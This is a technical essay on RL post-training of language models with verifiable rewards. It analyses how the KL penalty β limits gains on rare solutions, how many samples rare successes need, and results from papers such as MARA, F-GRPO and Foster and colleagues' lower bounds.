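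and leaves the other rewards alone. A threshold defines which responses count as good, and with a 0/1 verifier these are simply the correct ones. Putting r̄ into the tilting formula gives π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β). The right-hand side does not depend on y, so every good response ends up with the same probability.

If the coordinate solution and the symmetry argument were each a single response, MARA at β = 0.1 would give them rewards of 1 and 1.46, and each would have a probability of almost exactly one half under the ideal solution. The symmetry argument's multiplier would be about 167 instead of 3.3. MARA can exceed the earlier limits because its bonus grows as a response's base probability falls, so the rewards no longer have the fixed upper limit on which the ceiling depends.

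GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model with 3 billion parameters to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. In many of the MARA runs, the model produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. Exact tilting would have kept the base model's ratio between the two numbers, so the ordinary runs may have favored one number more than the ideal solution would. A later section examines this kind of collapse.

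Other tests had more modest results. In a creative chat task, two versions of MARA scored 1.45 and 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for another standard method. Their replies varied more in wording but no more in meaning, according to an embedding-based measure. In four comparisons on drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules on average than the method it modified, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the comparisons.

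None of these tasks involved long mathematical reasoning. MARA is harder to apply there because it equalises the probabilities of individual responses, and one method of solving a problem may correspond to vastly more traces than another. Equal probability for every correct trace would favour whichever method has the largest number of distinct write-ups, including long-winded ones. The bonuses could also become very large. If two correct traces differ by 300 nats in log-probability, the rarer one gets a bonus of 30 at β = 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for being correct. A practical version would need a way to recognise that two traces use the same method, and the rare method would still have to appear in a batch.

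*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes inverse probability scaling, another correction based on rarity, for policies that settle on a few of many equally rewarded solutions. A less ambitious aim is to preserve the shares that rare methods already have. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train towards the filtered model, using a family of divergences that can be adjusted to trade precision against diversity. On a benchmark of theorem proving in the formal language Lean, their method achieved better coverage than earlier methods. Even perfect training towards this target, however, would leave a method that accounts for 1% of the base model's successes at 1%.

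### Twenty steps in a row

For solving a problem by any method, the relevant base probability is c. A simple model shows how c could become very small. Suppose that a solution needs k steps, the base model takes each one correctly with probability s, and a single mistake ruins the answer. Then

c = s^k.

With s = 0.5 and k = 20, c is 2⁻²⁰, or slightly less than one in a million, the case for which Dymetman's formula gave β = 0.072 for a 50% success rate. In general, ln(1/c) equals k · ln(1/s), so when c is small the required β is about

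β = 1 / (k · ln(1/s)).

Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the required β, and 100 steps would need β = 0.014. Making a step with s = 0.5 certain adds 0.69 nats of divergence, but the total reward is 1 however many steps the trace has.

The same formula gives the longest chain of steps at which the ideal solution still succeeds about half the time.

| Probability of each step | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.001 |
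|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 steps | 36 steps | 1,440 steps |
| 0.9 | 95 steps | 237 steps | 9,490 steps |
| 0.99 | 995 steps | 2,490 steps | 99,500 steps |

Beyond these lengths, the success rate falls quickly because each extra step multiplies the odds by about s. At β = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the ideal solution succeeds 96% of the time with 10 steps, 57% with 14 and 2% with 20. Small improvements in the base model also have a large effect. If further pretraining raised s from 0.5 to 0.6, c for the 20-step problem would rise 38-fold, and the ideal success rate at β = 0.1 would rise from 2% to 45%.

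Tilting improves some steps more than others. The ideal probability of a step is its base probability times the ratio of Z after the step to Z before it, where Z at each point is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible continuations. For the 20-step problem at β = 0.072, Z is 2 at the start, 3 after one correct step, 5 after two and 9 after three. After a wrong step it is 1, because reward is no longer possible. The ideal solution therefore takes the first step correctly with probability 0.5 × 3/2, or 75%, the second with probability 83%, the third with 90% and the fifth with 97%. The product over all 20 steps is 50%.

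Half of the remaining failures thus happen at the first step. A correct first step leads to the reward only if the other 19 steps are also correct, and at this β the reward only just outweighs the divergence from the base model needed to make the whole chain correct. After several correct steps, most of that divergence has already occurred, and the reward justifies the rest.

### Whether longer solutions must be rarer

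In the calculation above, the probability of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. But the calculation makes the strong assumptions that there is only one route to the answer, that all steps are equally hard, and that no mistake can be repaired. Extra routes alone would make a considerable difference. If a thousand separate 20-step routes led to the answer, c would be about 0.001, and a 50% success rate would require a β of 0.144 rather than 0.072.

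Steps also differ from tokens. In the step model, k would count the difficult decisions, because most tokens in a piece of reasoning are easy to predict from what comes before and a few set its direction. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this in its theory of pretraining with a quantity called the inherent variance. It adds up how unpredictable each token is, as measured by the features the model uses, and so serves as an effective length. A 5,000-token trace may have an effective length far below 5,000.

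Their main subject is how to measure the gap between a base model and a better policy. They define the *coverage profile* as the share of a target policy's responses to which the base model gives too little probability:

Cov_N = the probability, for y drawn from the target π, that π(y) / π_ref(y) is at least N.

A low value is good. If Cov_100 is 0.2, the base model gives 80% of the target's responses more than a hundredth of their probability under the target. Trace length matters much less here than in the perplexity table, because the target also gives each long trace a tiny probability. A trace with probability 10⁻⁴⁶⁷ under the base model is well covered if the target gives it 10⁻⁴⁶⁵.

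For a single problem, the coverage profile leads directly to a lower bound on c. Take a target that always answers correctly, and suppose that Cov_N = ε. The traces that are not in the poorly covered share have a total probability of 1 − ε under the target, and the base model gives each of them more than 1/N of its target probability. Hence

c ≥ (1 − ε) / N.

With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, c is at least 0.0008, regardless of trace length. If the target is the filtered model, the ratio is exactly 1/c for every trace. The coverage profile is then 1 up to N = 1/c and 0 beyond it.

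KL divergence is the average of the log ratio, whereas the coverage profile describes its upper tail, so the divergence can grow with trace length while the poorly covered share stays the same. Suppose that a base model matches the target on 99% of traces, and on the other 1% its log-probability is too low by one nat per token. The divergence of the target from the base model is then about 10 nats for traces of 1,000 tokens and about 100 nats for traces of 10,000 tokens, but the poorly covered share is 1% in both cases.

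Chen and colleagues prove that the divergence can grow in this way even for a family of models with a single adjustable parameter. For any method of fitting these models to n examples of length H, there are data that leave a divergence of at least H/(4n) with at least 25% probability. They also trained models on a graph reasoning task at three sequence lengths. The final divergence grew in proportion to length, while the coverage profile converged to about the same level for all three.

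This matters because a general inequality links the two measures:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1).

Keeping the poorly covered share below ε therefore seems to require an N of about exp(KL/ε). If KL grows in proportion to length, N grows exponentially with length, which matches the pessimistic conclusion of the step model. The inequality is correct but can be very loose. For a simplified language model with d parameters, Chen and colleagues prove a direct bound on the coverage profile of roughly d/n, which depends on length only through logarithms.

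A model may learn almost nothing about a small part of the data without being much worse on the rest. Suppose one response in a thousand uses a certain idea, and the training set has 100 examples. There is a 90% chance that none of them uses the idea. A model that fits the observed frequencies exactly then gives the idea probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite even though the model covers 99.9% of responses.

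The result guarantees little for an individual hard problem. The coverage profile is an average over prompts and responses, so the missing 0.1% in that example could be the only solution to the one problem of interest. The theory also assumes that the model can represent the data distribution exactly and that successful responses are already reasonably common in the training data. If 10% of the data for a task are correct, a poorly covered share of ε in the data could be as much as 10ε of the correct responses. Chen and colleagues also show that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the basic algorithm for training neural networks, can leave a poorly covered share that grows in proportion to length, and that rescaling its updates removes this dependence. Good coverage of long solutions is therefore possible with suitable data and training, but a large pretraining run does not ensure it for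 every problem.

### When extra length gives extra chances

A longer trace can also make success more likely, if the model uses the additional tokens to try again. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define T as the number of tokens that the base model needs to reach its first correct solution, and compare its average with the number of tokens H that the developer allows. The ratio

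ξ = H / E[T]

is the *relative budget*. When ξ is far below 1, almost every trace runs out of tokens before it reaches a solution. When ξ is near 1, successes and failures are both common, and when it is large most traces succeed.

In a more specific version of the theory, a problem requires K insights, which arrive at random at a rate of p per token. The time to a solution, T, has a mean of K/p and follows a gamma distribution, the standard distribution for the waiting time until the Kth random event. The main difference from the model with c = s^k is that a failed attempt at an insight only delays the solution, whereas in that model the first failure is final.

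The comparison is easier in a discrete version that keeps the 20 steps and the 50% chance of success at each attempt, but lets the model repeat a step until it gets it right. The table gives the chance of completing all 20 steps within a fixed number of attempts, and the probability of any particular sequence of successes and failures.

| Attempts allowed | Probability of one sequence | Success probability c | Ideal success rate at β = 0.1 |
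|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2% |
| 22 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 57% |
| 25 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.2% | 98% |
| 30 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.9% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 56% | above 99.99% |

Increasing the number of attempts from 20 to 40 makes success about 590,000 times more likely, even though each individual sequence becomes about a million times less likely. Two spare attempts raise c more than 60-fold and make a 50% success rate achievable with β = 0.1.

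Whether real reasoning behaves like this depends on how often a model detects a mistake and can recover from it. If it cannot distinguish a wrong step from a right one, further attempts do not help, and c is again close to s^k. Most long solutions probably contain some steps where the model can detect a mistake and others where it can't.

Wachi and colleagues tested the theory on language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 100 traces for each of 20 problems from two mathematics benchmarks and simulated different token limits. The learning signal was negligible when ξ was below 0.8, appeared at around 1 and was strongest at about 1.5 to 2. They then trained two of the models with GRPO under different token limits. Accuracy after training was very low at small ξ, rose sharply as ξ approached 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5.

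These experiments give only limited support to the idea that extra tokens let a model solve problems it would otherwise fail. Wachi and colleagues estimated the average time to a solution from the lengths of correct traces. A limit well below that length cuts off most solutions the model would have completed, so a sharp rise near ξ = 1 is to be expected even if the model never corrects a mistake. The solution lengths of two models fitted a gamma distribution well, but those of the third had two peaks. The theory also excludes problems with an infinite expected time to a solution, and it uses a reward that is larger for earlier solutions. Wachi and colleagues leave the ordinary 0/1 reward as an open problem.

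Measurements on other trained models also show no fixed relation between trace length and success. In Wu and colleagues' data, ProRL's traces on five mathematics benchmarks averaged 6,479 tokens, against 10,422 for its base model, and its accuracy was higher, at 65% against 55%. In a larger model trained with a different method, the average length rose from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens while accuracy rose from 43% to 61%. ProRL's base model had longer traces and lower accuracy on the AIME than on MATH-500, but the AIME problems are also much harder.

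## How many samples it takes to find a rare success

The tilted distribution is the optimum when the reward of every possible trace is counted, but a training run has only the rewards of the traces sampled so far. For a problem with c = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.04, the tilted distribution succeeds 99.999% of the time. Until the model produces a correct trace, however, the rewards are the same as for an impossible problem, so they can't guide training towards that distribution.

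### Waiting for the first success

Each sample fails with probability 1 − c, so the chance of at least one success in N independent samples is

1 − (1 − c)^N.

This is the pass@k formula with N in place of k. For small c it is close to 1 − exp(−cN), so only the product cN matters. The first success takes 1/c samples on average. Drawing 1/c samples gives a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 3/c samples.

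| Success probability c | Samples for a 95% chance of a success | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 298 | 85% |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 98.4% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 99.84% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,000,000 | 99.998% |

When all 16 traces in a GRPO group fail, every advantage is zero. Scoring failures −1 instead of 0 doesn't change this, because the group's mean reward shifts by the same amount. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the update still pulls the model towards the base model, but it contains no information about how to solve the problem. For a fixed model, larger groups don't reduce the total number of samples needed to find a success, because a hundred groups of 16 are as likely to contain one as a single group of 1,600.

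An algorithm that skips the subtraction and penalises failures directly would make the sampled failures less likely, but the probability it frees would go to all the other traces, and at c = 10⁻⁶ nearly all of those are also wrong.

DeepSeek's run sampled about 5.3 million traces. If all of them had been attempts at one problem with c = 10⁻⁶, about five would have been correct on average.

### What 8,192 failures prove

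A model with c = 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ has a 95% chance of at least one success in 8,192 attempts. After 8,192 failures in a row, we can therefore be 95% confident that c is below 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of failures. It is about 1.2% after 256 failures, the sample budget Wu and colleagues used to compare training checkpoints. After 16,384 failures, their largest budget, it is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

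These limits allow very different values of c. If c is just below 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, the ideal solution at β = 0.1 succeeds 89% of the time, and GRPO with groups of 16 would need about 170 groups on average to sample its first success. If c is 10⁻⁹, the ideal solution succeeds 0.002% of the time, and the first success takes a billion samples on average. Zero successes in 8,192 attempts would happen about 5% of the time in the first case and would be almost certain in the second. So when a trained model solves a problem on which its base model failed 8,192 times, its probability of success may have risen a great deal or fairly little.

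Verifier errors also matter at this scale, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If the verifier wrongly accepts one incorrect trace in 10,000, then 8,192 attempts at an impossible problem have a 56% chance of producing at least one false success. The effect is worse during training. If a problem's true success probability is 10⁻⁶, false successes would outnumber real ones by a hundred to one, and tilting would raise the probability of both by the same factor. Even a verifier that compares final answers perfectly will accept lucky guesses. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Rare successes are useful for learning to reason only if sound reasoning produces them more often than luck or verifier error does.

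### Which limit binds first

Training is likely to find a success if c is well above 1/N. The ideal solution succeeds more than half the time if c is above about exp(−1/β). Comparing these two thresholds shows which limit is stricter. The ceiling, exp(1/β), is lower than the number of samples N only if

β > 1 / ln N.

For 10⁴ samples of a problem, this value is about 0.11, and for 10⁶ it is about 0.07. 10¹² samples would lower it only to 0.036. A more typical problem might appear in ten groups of 16, and with those 160 samples, the ceiling is the stricter limit only if β is above 0.2.

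Suppose training samples a problem 10,000 times. At β = 0.2, a problem with c = 0.001 would yield about ten successes, but the ideal solution would solve it only 13% of the time, so the penalty is the obstacle. At β = 0.04, the ideal solution would solve most problems with c above about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but training is unlikely to find a success for any problem with c far below 10⁻⁴. The ideal solution exists for success probabilities between these two values, a range of seven orders of magnitude, but training would almost certainly miss it. At DeepSeek's β of 0.001, the penalty's ceiling has no practical effect on discovery.

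When the penalty is small, the number of samples needed to find a rare solution determines whether a run can learn it. That number applies to a learner that keeps sampling from the base model until the solution appears. An algorithm that searches in a more directed way might need fewer samples.

### A lower bound for any algorithm

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how much a cleverer search could reduce the number of queries and samples needed. They count *reward queries* and *sampling calls* separately. A reward query returns the score of one response, and a sampling call draws one response to a prompt from a model. In the weaker version of their framework, the learner can sample only from the base model. In the stronger version, it can choose any parameter setting and sample from the resulting model.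 In both, the learner can find out which responses the models tend to produce only by sampling.

The models in the theory are tilted versions of the base model. Each response has a known list of d numerical features once it has been sampled, and a model's parameters are d weights θ:

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ / β),

where φ(y) is the feature list and the angle brackets denote the weighted sum. If the true reward is such a weighted sum, the ideal solution belongs to this family.

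Their measure of difficulty is the *coverage coefficient*, C_cov, the largest multiplier that any response to any prompt has under the ideal solution. It cannot exceed the ceiling. In the coverage profile, C_cov is the value of N beyond which the poorly covered share is zero. For one problem with a 0/1 verifier, it is the multiplier common to all correct traces.

One simple way to sample from the tilted distribution is to draw traces from the base model, keep every correct one, and keep each incorrect one with probability exp(−1/β). The kept traces follow the tilted distribution exactly, and getting each one takes C_cov draws on average. For c = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.04, that is almost 1/c, or a million draws. Strengthening the penalty to β = 0.1 reduces it to about 21,600, but only because 98% of the traces in the tilted distribution are then incorrect.

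In summary form, the result of Foster and colleagues is that the number of sampling calls must be at least of the order of

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}.

The theorem itself is more specific. Take any C\* and Y of at least 2, and an algorithm that works on every problem with at most Y responses, a maximum reward of 1, weights θ of length at most 1 and a coverage coefficient of at most C\*. In the proof, "works" means coming within 1/4 of the best penalised objective with a probability of at least 3/4. Then the algorithm needs either at least Y/8 reward queries or at least a constant times

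min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C\*}

sampling calls. The first alternative amounts to checking a fixed share of all possible responses, which is hopeless for long traces. The term with d drops out if d is at least 1/β³, or 1,000 for β = 0.1. The middle term is the square root of the ceiling, so at β = 0.1 the theorem guarantees a cost of the order of 150 calls, where the summary suggests 22,000.

The proof constructs a problem with one rewarded response hidden among many. The base model gives this response a small probability, the larger of 1/C\* and exp(−1/(2β)), and gives the remaining probability to a single useless response. The square root comes from this choice of probability, which is high enough for the ideal solution to score at least 1/2. An algorithm that ignores the hidden response therefore cannot come within 1/4 of the optimum. The hidden response's features point in a random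 direction in d dimensions, and all other responses have features of zero.

An algorithm then has three options. It can submit responses to the verifier blindly, each with about a 1/Y chance of being right. It can guess weights θ and sample from that model, but this raises the hidden response's probability by more than a factor of about 2.7 only if the overlap between the guess and the hidden direction exceeds β. Two random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the probability of such an overlap is at most exp(−β²d/2). The third option is to sample from the base model until the hidden response appears.

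The bound is therefore a worst-case result. It shows that no algorithm can use fewer samples than plain sampling on every problem of this kind, but it doesn't establish how many real problems resemble the needle-in-a-haystack construction, which uses one prompt and makes every failure equally uninformative.

### Exploration can save checks but not samples

The number of reward queries, by contrast, doesn't have to depend on how rare good responses are. Ordinary online training, which samples from the current model and scores the responses, can need as many reward queries as the coverage coefficient. But XPO, an earlier algorithm that adds a bonus for exploring, needs only about d²/ε² queries, ignoring logarithms, to come within ε of the best objective value.

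The saving is possible because the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Once the learner has scored enough responses to estimate the d weights, it can predict the scores of responses it has never submitted, so even a million responses that differ only in familiar ways need few further checks. But prediction helps only with responses the learner can produce, and it still has to sample a trace with an unfamiliar, valuable feature before it can identify that trace as worth checking.

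*SpannerSampling*, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, separates the number of reward requests from the number of samples drawn from the base model. In its first phase, it draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests rewards only when the difference between their features points in a direction that the pairs scored so far cover poorly. These scored pairs, called the spanner, stay limited in number however long the sampling continues. In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits the weights to the scores, samples from a tilted version of the base model by keeping and discarding base samples as above, and adds the new scores to its data. It ignores predicted rewards in directions that the spanner does not cover, which stops an unreliable estimate from greatly increasing the number of base samples needed.

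With a maximum reward of 1, and again ignoring logarithms, the number of reward queries is at most about

T_data = d² / (β · min{ε, β}),

and the number of sampling calls at most about C_cov · T_data² / β². The second expression grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, as the lower bound suggests it must, but the other factors are enormous. With d = 1,000 and β = ε = 0.1, they come to 10⁸ reward queries and about 2 × 10²² sampling calls. The guarantee describes how the costs grow and is far from a practical recipe. Each response from the finished policy also takes on the order of C_cov base-model samples, so the algorithm never turns the rare success into something that the model produces in one attempt.

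Foster and colleagues also prove that algorithms exploring only with models from the family π_θ, such as XPO, cannot in general keep both reward queries and running time low, even if the running time may grow polynomially with exp(1/β). The proof assumes a standard conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems.

Saving reward queries is valuable when a human expert or a slow formal proof checker supplies the score. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, comparing answers takes almost no compute, while generating thousands of tokens takes a lot. Exploration cannot reduce the amount of sampling needed in the worst case.

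### Many prompts and one set of weights

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyse an algorithm closer to those in use and include learning across prompts. Their model generates a response of H tokens, each from a vocabulary of V. It computes each token's probability from fixed features with one trainable weight vector, which is like training only the last layer of a network. Each prompt has exactly one correct response. They assume that some weight vector of length 1 gives every correct token a score at least γ higher than any alternative, provided that the preceding tokens are correct. The margin γ measures how clearly the features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones.

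The algorithm samples a response, checks whether all of it is correct, and updates the weights only if it is. Let α be a lower limit on the probability of sampling the correct response, and let π_α be the share of prompts that meet it throughout training. After T updates with a suitable learning rate, the average probability of error on those prompts is at most about

1 / (π_α · α · γ² · T),

ignoring logarithms. With one correct response per prompt, the base model's α is simply its success probability c. The cost is thus proportional to 1/c again, now for a complete learning procedure and with a factor for how hard the task is to learn.

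Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the *likelihood quantile* to describe a whole set of prompts. Ignoring ties, all but a fraction ε of prompts have a likelihood above the quantile at ε. Suppose the probability of a correct response is 10⁻² for 900 of 1,000 prompts, 10⁻⁵ for 90, and 10⁻¹² for the other 10. Reducing the error to somewhat above 10% depends on the 10⁻² group. Reducing it to 5% depends on successes that occur once in 100,000 samples, and reducing it below 1% depends on the last ten prompts, where successes occur once in a trillion samples.

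A more efficient version of the algorithm first tries the current model and searches further only if that attempt fails. It then draws up to m responses, half from the base model and half uniformly at random, where m is about one over the likelihood quantile at ε. The total number of reward queries is about

(m + 1/ε) / γ².

The two terms add instead of multiplying because the current model soon answers most prompts without a search. Only about 1/γ² failures occur before the weights are good enough, and each failure requires a search of up to m queries.

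With the uniform draws, m is at most V^H, the number of possible responses, which is about 10¹⁹³ for 32 possible tokens and a length of 128. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that the dependence on the likelihood quantile is unavoidable in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, so the number of samples needed can be exponential in length for prompts on which the base model does no better than chance.

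Better pretraining does not remove the problem in this setting. For any pretraining method, there is a task on which the likelihood quantile at ε stays at or below V^(−H) when the method has fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples. With somewhat more examples, ordinary supervised training reaches an error of about ε. In this worst case, the base model either has already learned the prompts or does no better on them than a random string of tokens, so reinforcement learning on final answers is either unnecessary or hopeless. Real base models often fall in between, with success probabilities such as 10⁻³, and for them the upper bound is encouraging.

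A synthetic experiment with those 32 tokens and length 128 illustrates the barrier. The prompts were noisy copies of 32 vectors. For four of the vectors, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹². After 4,000 training steps with 1,024 samples each, these four had not improved, while prompts with a higher starting probability had. The four received about 500,000 samples in total, which at a probability of 10⁻¹² gives less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding a correct response. Training on the other 28 vectors could have helped, but the 32 vectors were perpendicular to each other, so most of what the model learned about one did not apply to the others.

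Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also estimated likelihood quantiles for Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, before and after post-training. On the hardest part of MATH-500, they estimated a likelihood of zero for both versions, and they take this as a sign that post-training did not extend what the base model could do. They used 64 responses per problem, and 64 failures on a single problem show only that c is below 4.6%. These data therefore cannot distinguish a moderately hard problem from one where success is exponentially rare.

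### Groups that succeed but miss the rare solution

Most real problems have many correct traces, and a group can then provide a strong learning signal without containing the rare method. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. Let c be the model's total success probability, τ the part of it that belongs to the rare method, and N the group size. The probability that a group has both successes and failures but no example of the rare method is

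(1 − τ)^N − (c − τ)^N − (1 − c)^N.

The first term is the chance that the rare method is absent from a group. The other two subtract the chances that all traces succeed by common methods and that all fail, since neither kind of group changes the model.

In the earlier geometry example, 30% of attempts succeed and 0.3% use the symmetry argument. The formula gives the chance that a group provides a signal but doesn't include the symmetry argument. That chance is 42% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 95% for groups of 16, 91% for groups of 32, 46% for groups of 256 and 5% for groups of 1,000. It is lower for very small groups because they often give no signal, and for very large groups because they usually include the rare method. The group sizes in common use are close to the worst.

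Such an update raises the probability of the common solutions in the group. Since probabilities must add up to one, the increase comes partly from traces outside the group, including correct ones. Plyusov and colleagues show that the total probability of success can rise while the probability of the unsampled correct traces falls. Exact tilting would multiply both by the same factor. In a simulation with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of success rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of the correct responses lost probability.

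They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model, with different group sizes. The table gives average results on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows how much less likely a fixed set of rare correct traces became, measured as the increase in negative log-likelihood.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Increase for rare traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 70.5% | – |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
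| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% | 0.46 |

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share of correct traces)^g, with g = 0.5 in this run. A group with one success in eight keeps 94% of its weight, and a group with seven keeps 35%. This weakens the reinforcement of solutions that are already common. It doesn't help a group with no successes, because its advantages are still zero.

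The pattern across group sizes fits the calculation, but smaller updates explain much of the gain from reweighting. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate to match the average reduction in the advantages, instead of reweighting, pass@256 rose from 64.1% to 69.2%, compared with 70.3% for F-GRPO. Adding a KL penalty brought it to 72.0%, with a slightly lower pass@1 than F-GRPO. Pass@k also fell during ordinary training in a maze task where each prompt had only one correct solution, and reweighting helped. Missing a rare method within a problem cannot cause that loss, so interference between problems must also play a part.

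### When learning carries over from other problems

The 1/c calculation treats c as fixed until the first success. In a real network, each update on one problem changes the parameters used for all the others, so c can rise or fall before training finds a correct trace. Real networks also learn new features, whereas the two theories assume fixed features. Foster and colleagues regard the extension to general networks as perhaps the most important open question.

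Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, give an example of c rising in this way. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. A model with 1.5 billion parameters never solved the hard version, which had ten branches of ten nodes, during training. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation stayed at zero, as expected. So did an objective that encourages varied attempts and two methods that score intermediate steps by whether continuations from them succeed. No continuations succeeded, so those scores were zero too.

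Replacing half of the training set with small graphs of five branches and five nodes solved the problem. The algorithm was the same and still rewarded only correct answers, but the model learned from the small graphs and began to succeed on the large ones. In a separate run, a model trained only on the small graphs solved about 65% of the large ones. It never sampled a large graph in training, so it didn't need the 1/c samples to find a first success on them.

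This does not contradict the lower bounds, because Foster and colleagues' construction has a single prompt and so no easier version to learn from. It means that 1/c is the number of samples needed to find a solution to a problem in isolation. A training set with a suitable range of difficulty can reduce that number by a factor that neither theory predicts.

The model has to learn something from the easier problems that it needs for the hard ones. Graphs with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. Graphs with paths of only two nodes did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up one connection. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the training set and still failed on the hard half. In a post about the same experiments, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) recommend mixing in all available easier versions, which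 worked without a search for the right difficulty.

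## How training procedures change the limit

The ceiling and the odds formula describe the exact optimum for a fixed reference model, a fixed β and a 0/1 reward. Few training runs meet all these conditions. Developers choose very different values of β, GRPO rescales the rewards, and some runs replace the reference model during training. A network may also be unable to represent the tilted distribution, or may not reach it in the time available.

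### Published penalty strengths

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used β = 0.1 to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which proposes a rival to GRPO, used β = 0.04 for its GRPO baseline. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a long training run similar to ProRL's, gives a much smaller value, β = 0.0001. The table shows the ceiling for a reward of 1 at each value of β.

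| Training run | β | Reference model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mroueh | 0.1 | fixed | 2.2 × 10⁴ |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO baseline | 0.04 | the model that sampled the latest traces | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ per round |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001 | replaced every 400 steps | about 10⁴³⁴ per reference |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | replaced several times | about 10⁴³⁴³ per reference |

At β = 0.0001, the ceiling has no practical effect. Even the 5,000-token trace with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶⁷ would become almost certain under exact tilting if it were the only correct one.

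Kruszewski and colleagues mention three recipes that use no penalty: DAPO, the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, and one from Mistral AI. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for dropping the penalty often concerns base models without supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA started from a model that already wrote coherent reasoning, and found that a small penalty made training more stable and helped keep outputs varied.

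### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's subtraction of the group mean does not affect the ideal solution, because only differences in reward matter, but its division by the standard deviation changes those differences. Mroueh analyses a version that adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If the model that sampled the traces succeeds with probability p, a correct trace scores (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p) + ε) and an incorrect one −p/√(p(1 − p) + ε). The gap between the two scores is

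1 / √(p(1 − p) + ε).

In the tilting formula, this gap takes the place of the reward difference of 1, so

odds of success after a round = exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p) + ε))) · c / (1 − c).

For p = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁵, the square root is about 0.0105, so dividing by it multiplies the exponent by about 95, from 1/β to 95/β. At β = 0.1, this raises the exponent from 10 to 953 and the maximum multiplier from 22,000 to about 10⁴¹⁴. The factor is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is about 2, so the division has at least roughly the effect of halving β.

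The exponent changes as the model improves. In each round, p is the success probability from the previous round, while c stays fixed because the reference model does. Mroueh proves that every fixed point of this recursion is above c, but the recursion need not converge. For β = 5, c = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the success probability goes from 0.1% to 35%, 0.15%, 14%, 0.18% and 10% in successive rounds. It oscillates because the division makes the exponent large while success is rare, but once success is common, the exponent shrinks and the penalty pulls the model back towards the reference.

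An exponent of 95/β requires the true value of p, but GRPO estimates p from each group of sampled traces. In a group of 16 with one success, the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect traces is only 4.1. At β = 0.1 the exponent is then 41, which would still allow a multiplier of about 9 × 10¹⁷. With G traces, the gap cannot exceed G/√(G − 1), or roughly √G, so a gap of 95 would take a group of about 9,000. At p = 10⁻⁴, almost all groups of 16 contain no success and so have no gap. On average, dividing by the standard deviation therefore strengthens the update for such a problem about fourfold, not 95-fold.

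In Mroueh's experiment, one pass through the training problems with groups of 16 raised average success on 1,319 test questions from 21% to 37.5%. Exact tilting at β = 0.1 would raise a question's success rate from 1% to 99.6% even without GRPO's division, so the trained model was far from the ideal solution. Some of the shortfall may be due to poor transfer to new questions. Success rates rose quickly to 1 on some questions and oscillated on others, much as the recursion predicts. Questions with no successes before training hardly changed. However, Mroueh estimated each rate from only 50 samples, and after 50 failures the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The ceiling at β = 0.1 would not have prevented most of these questions from improving.

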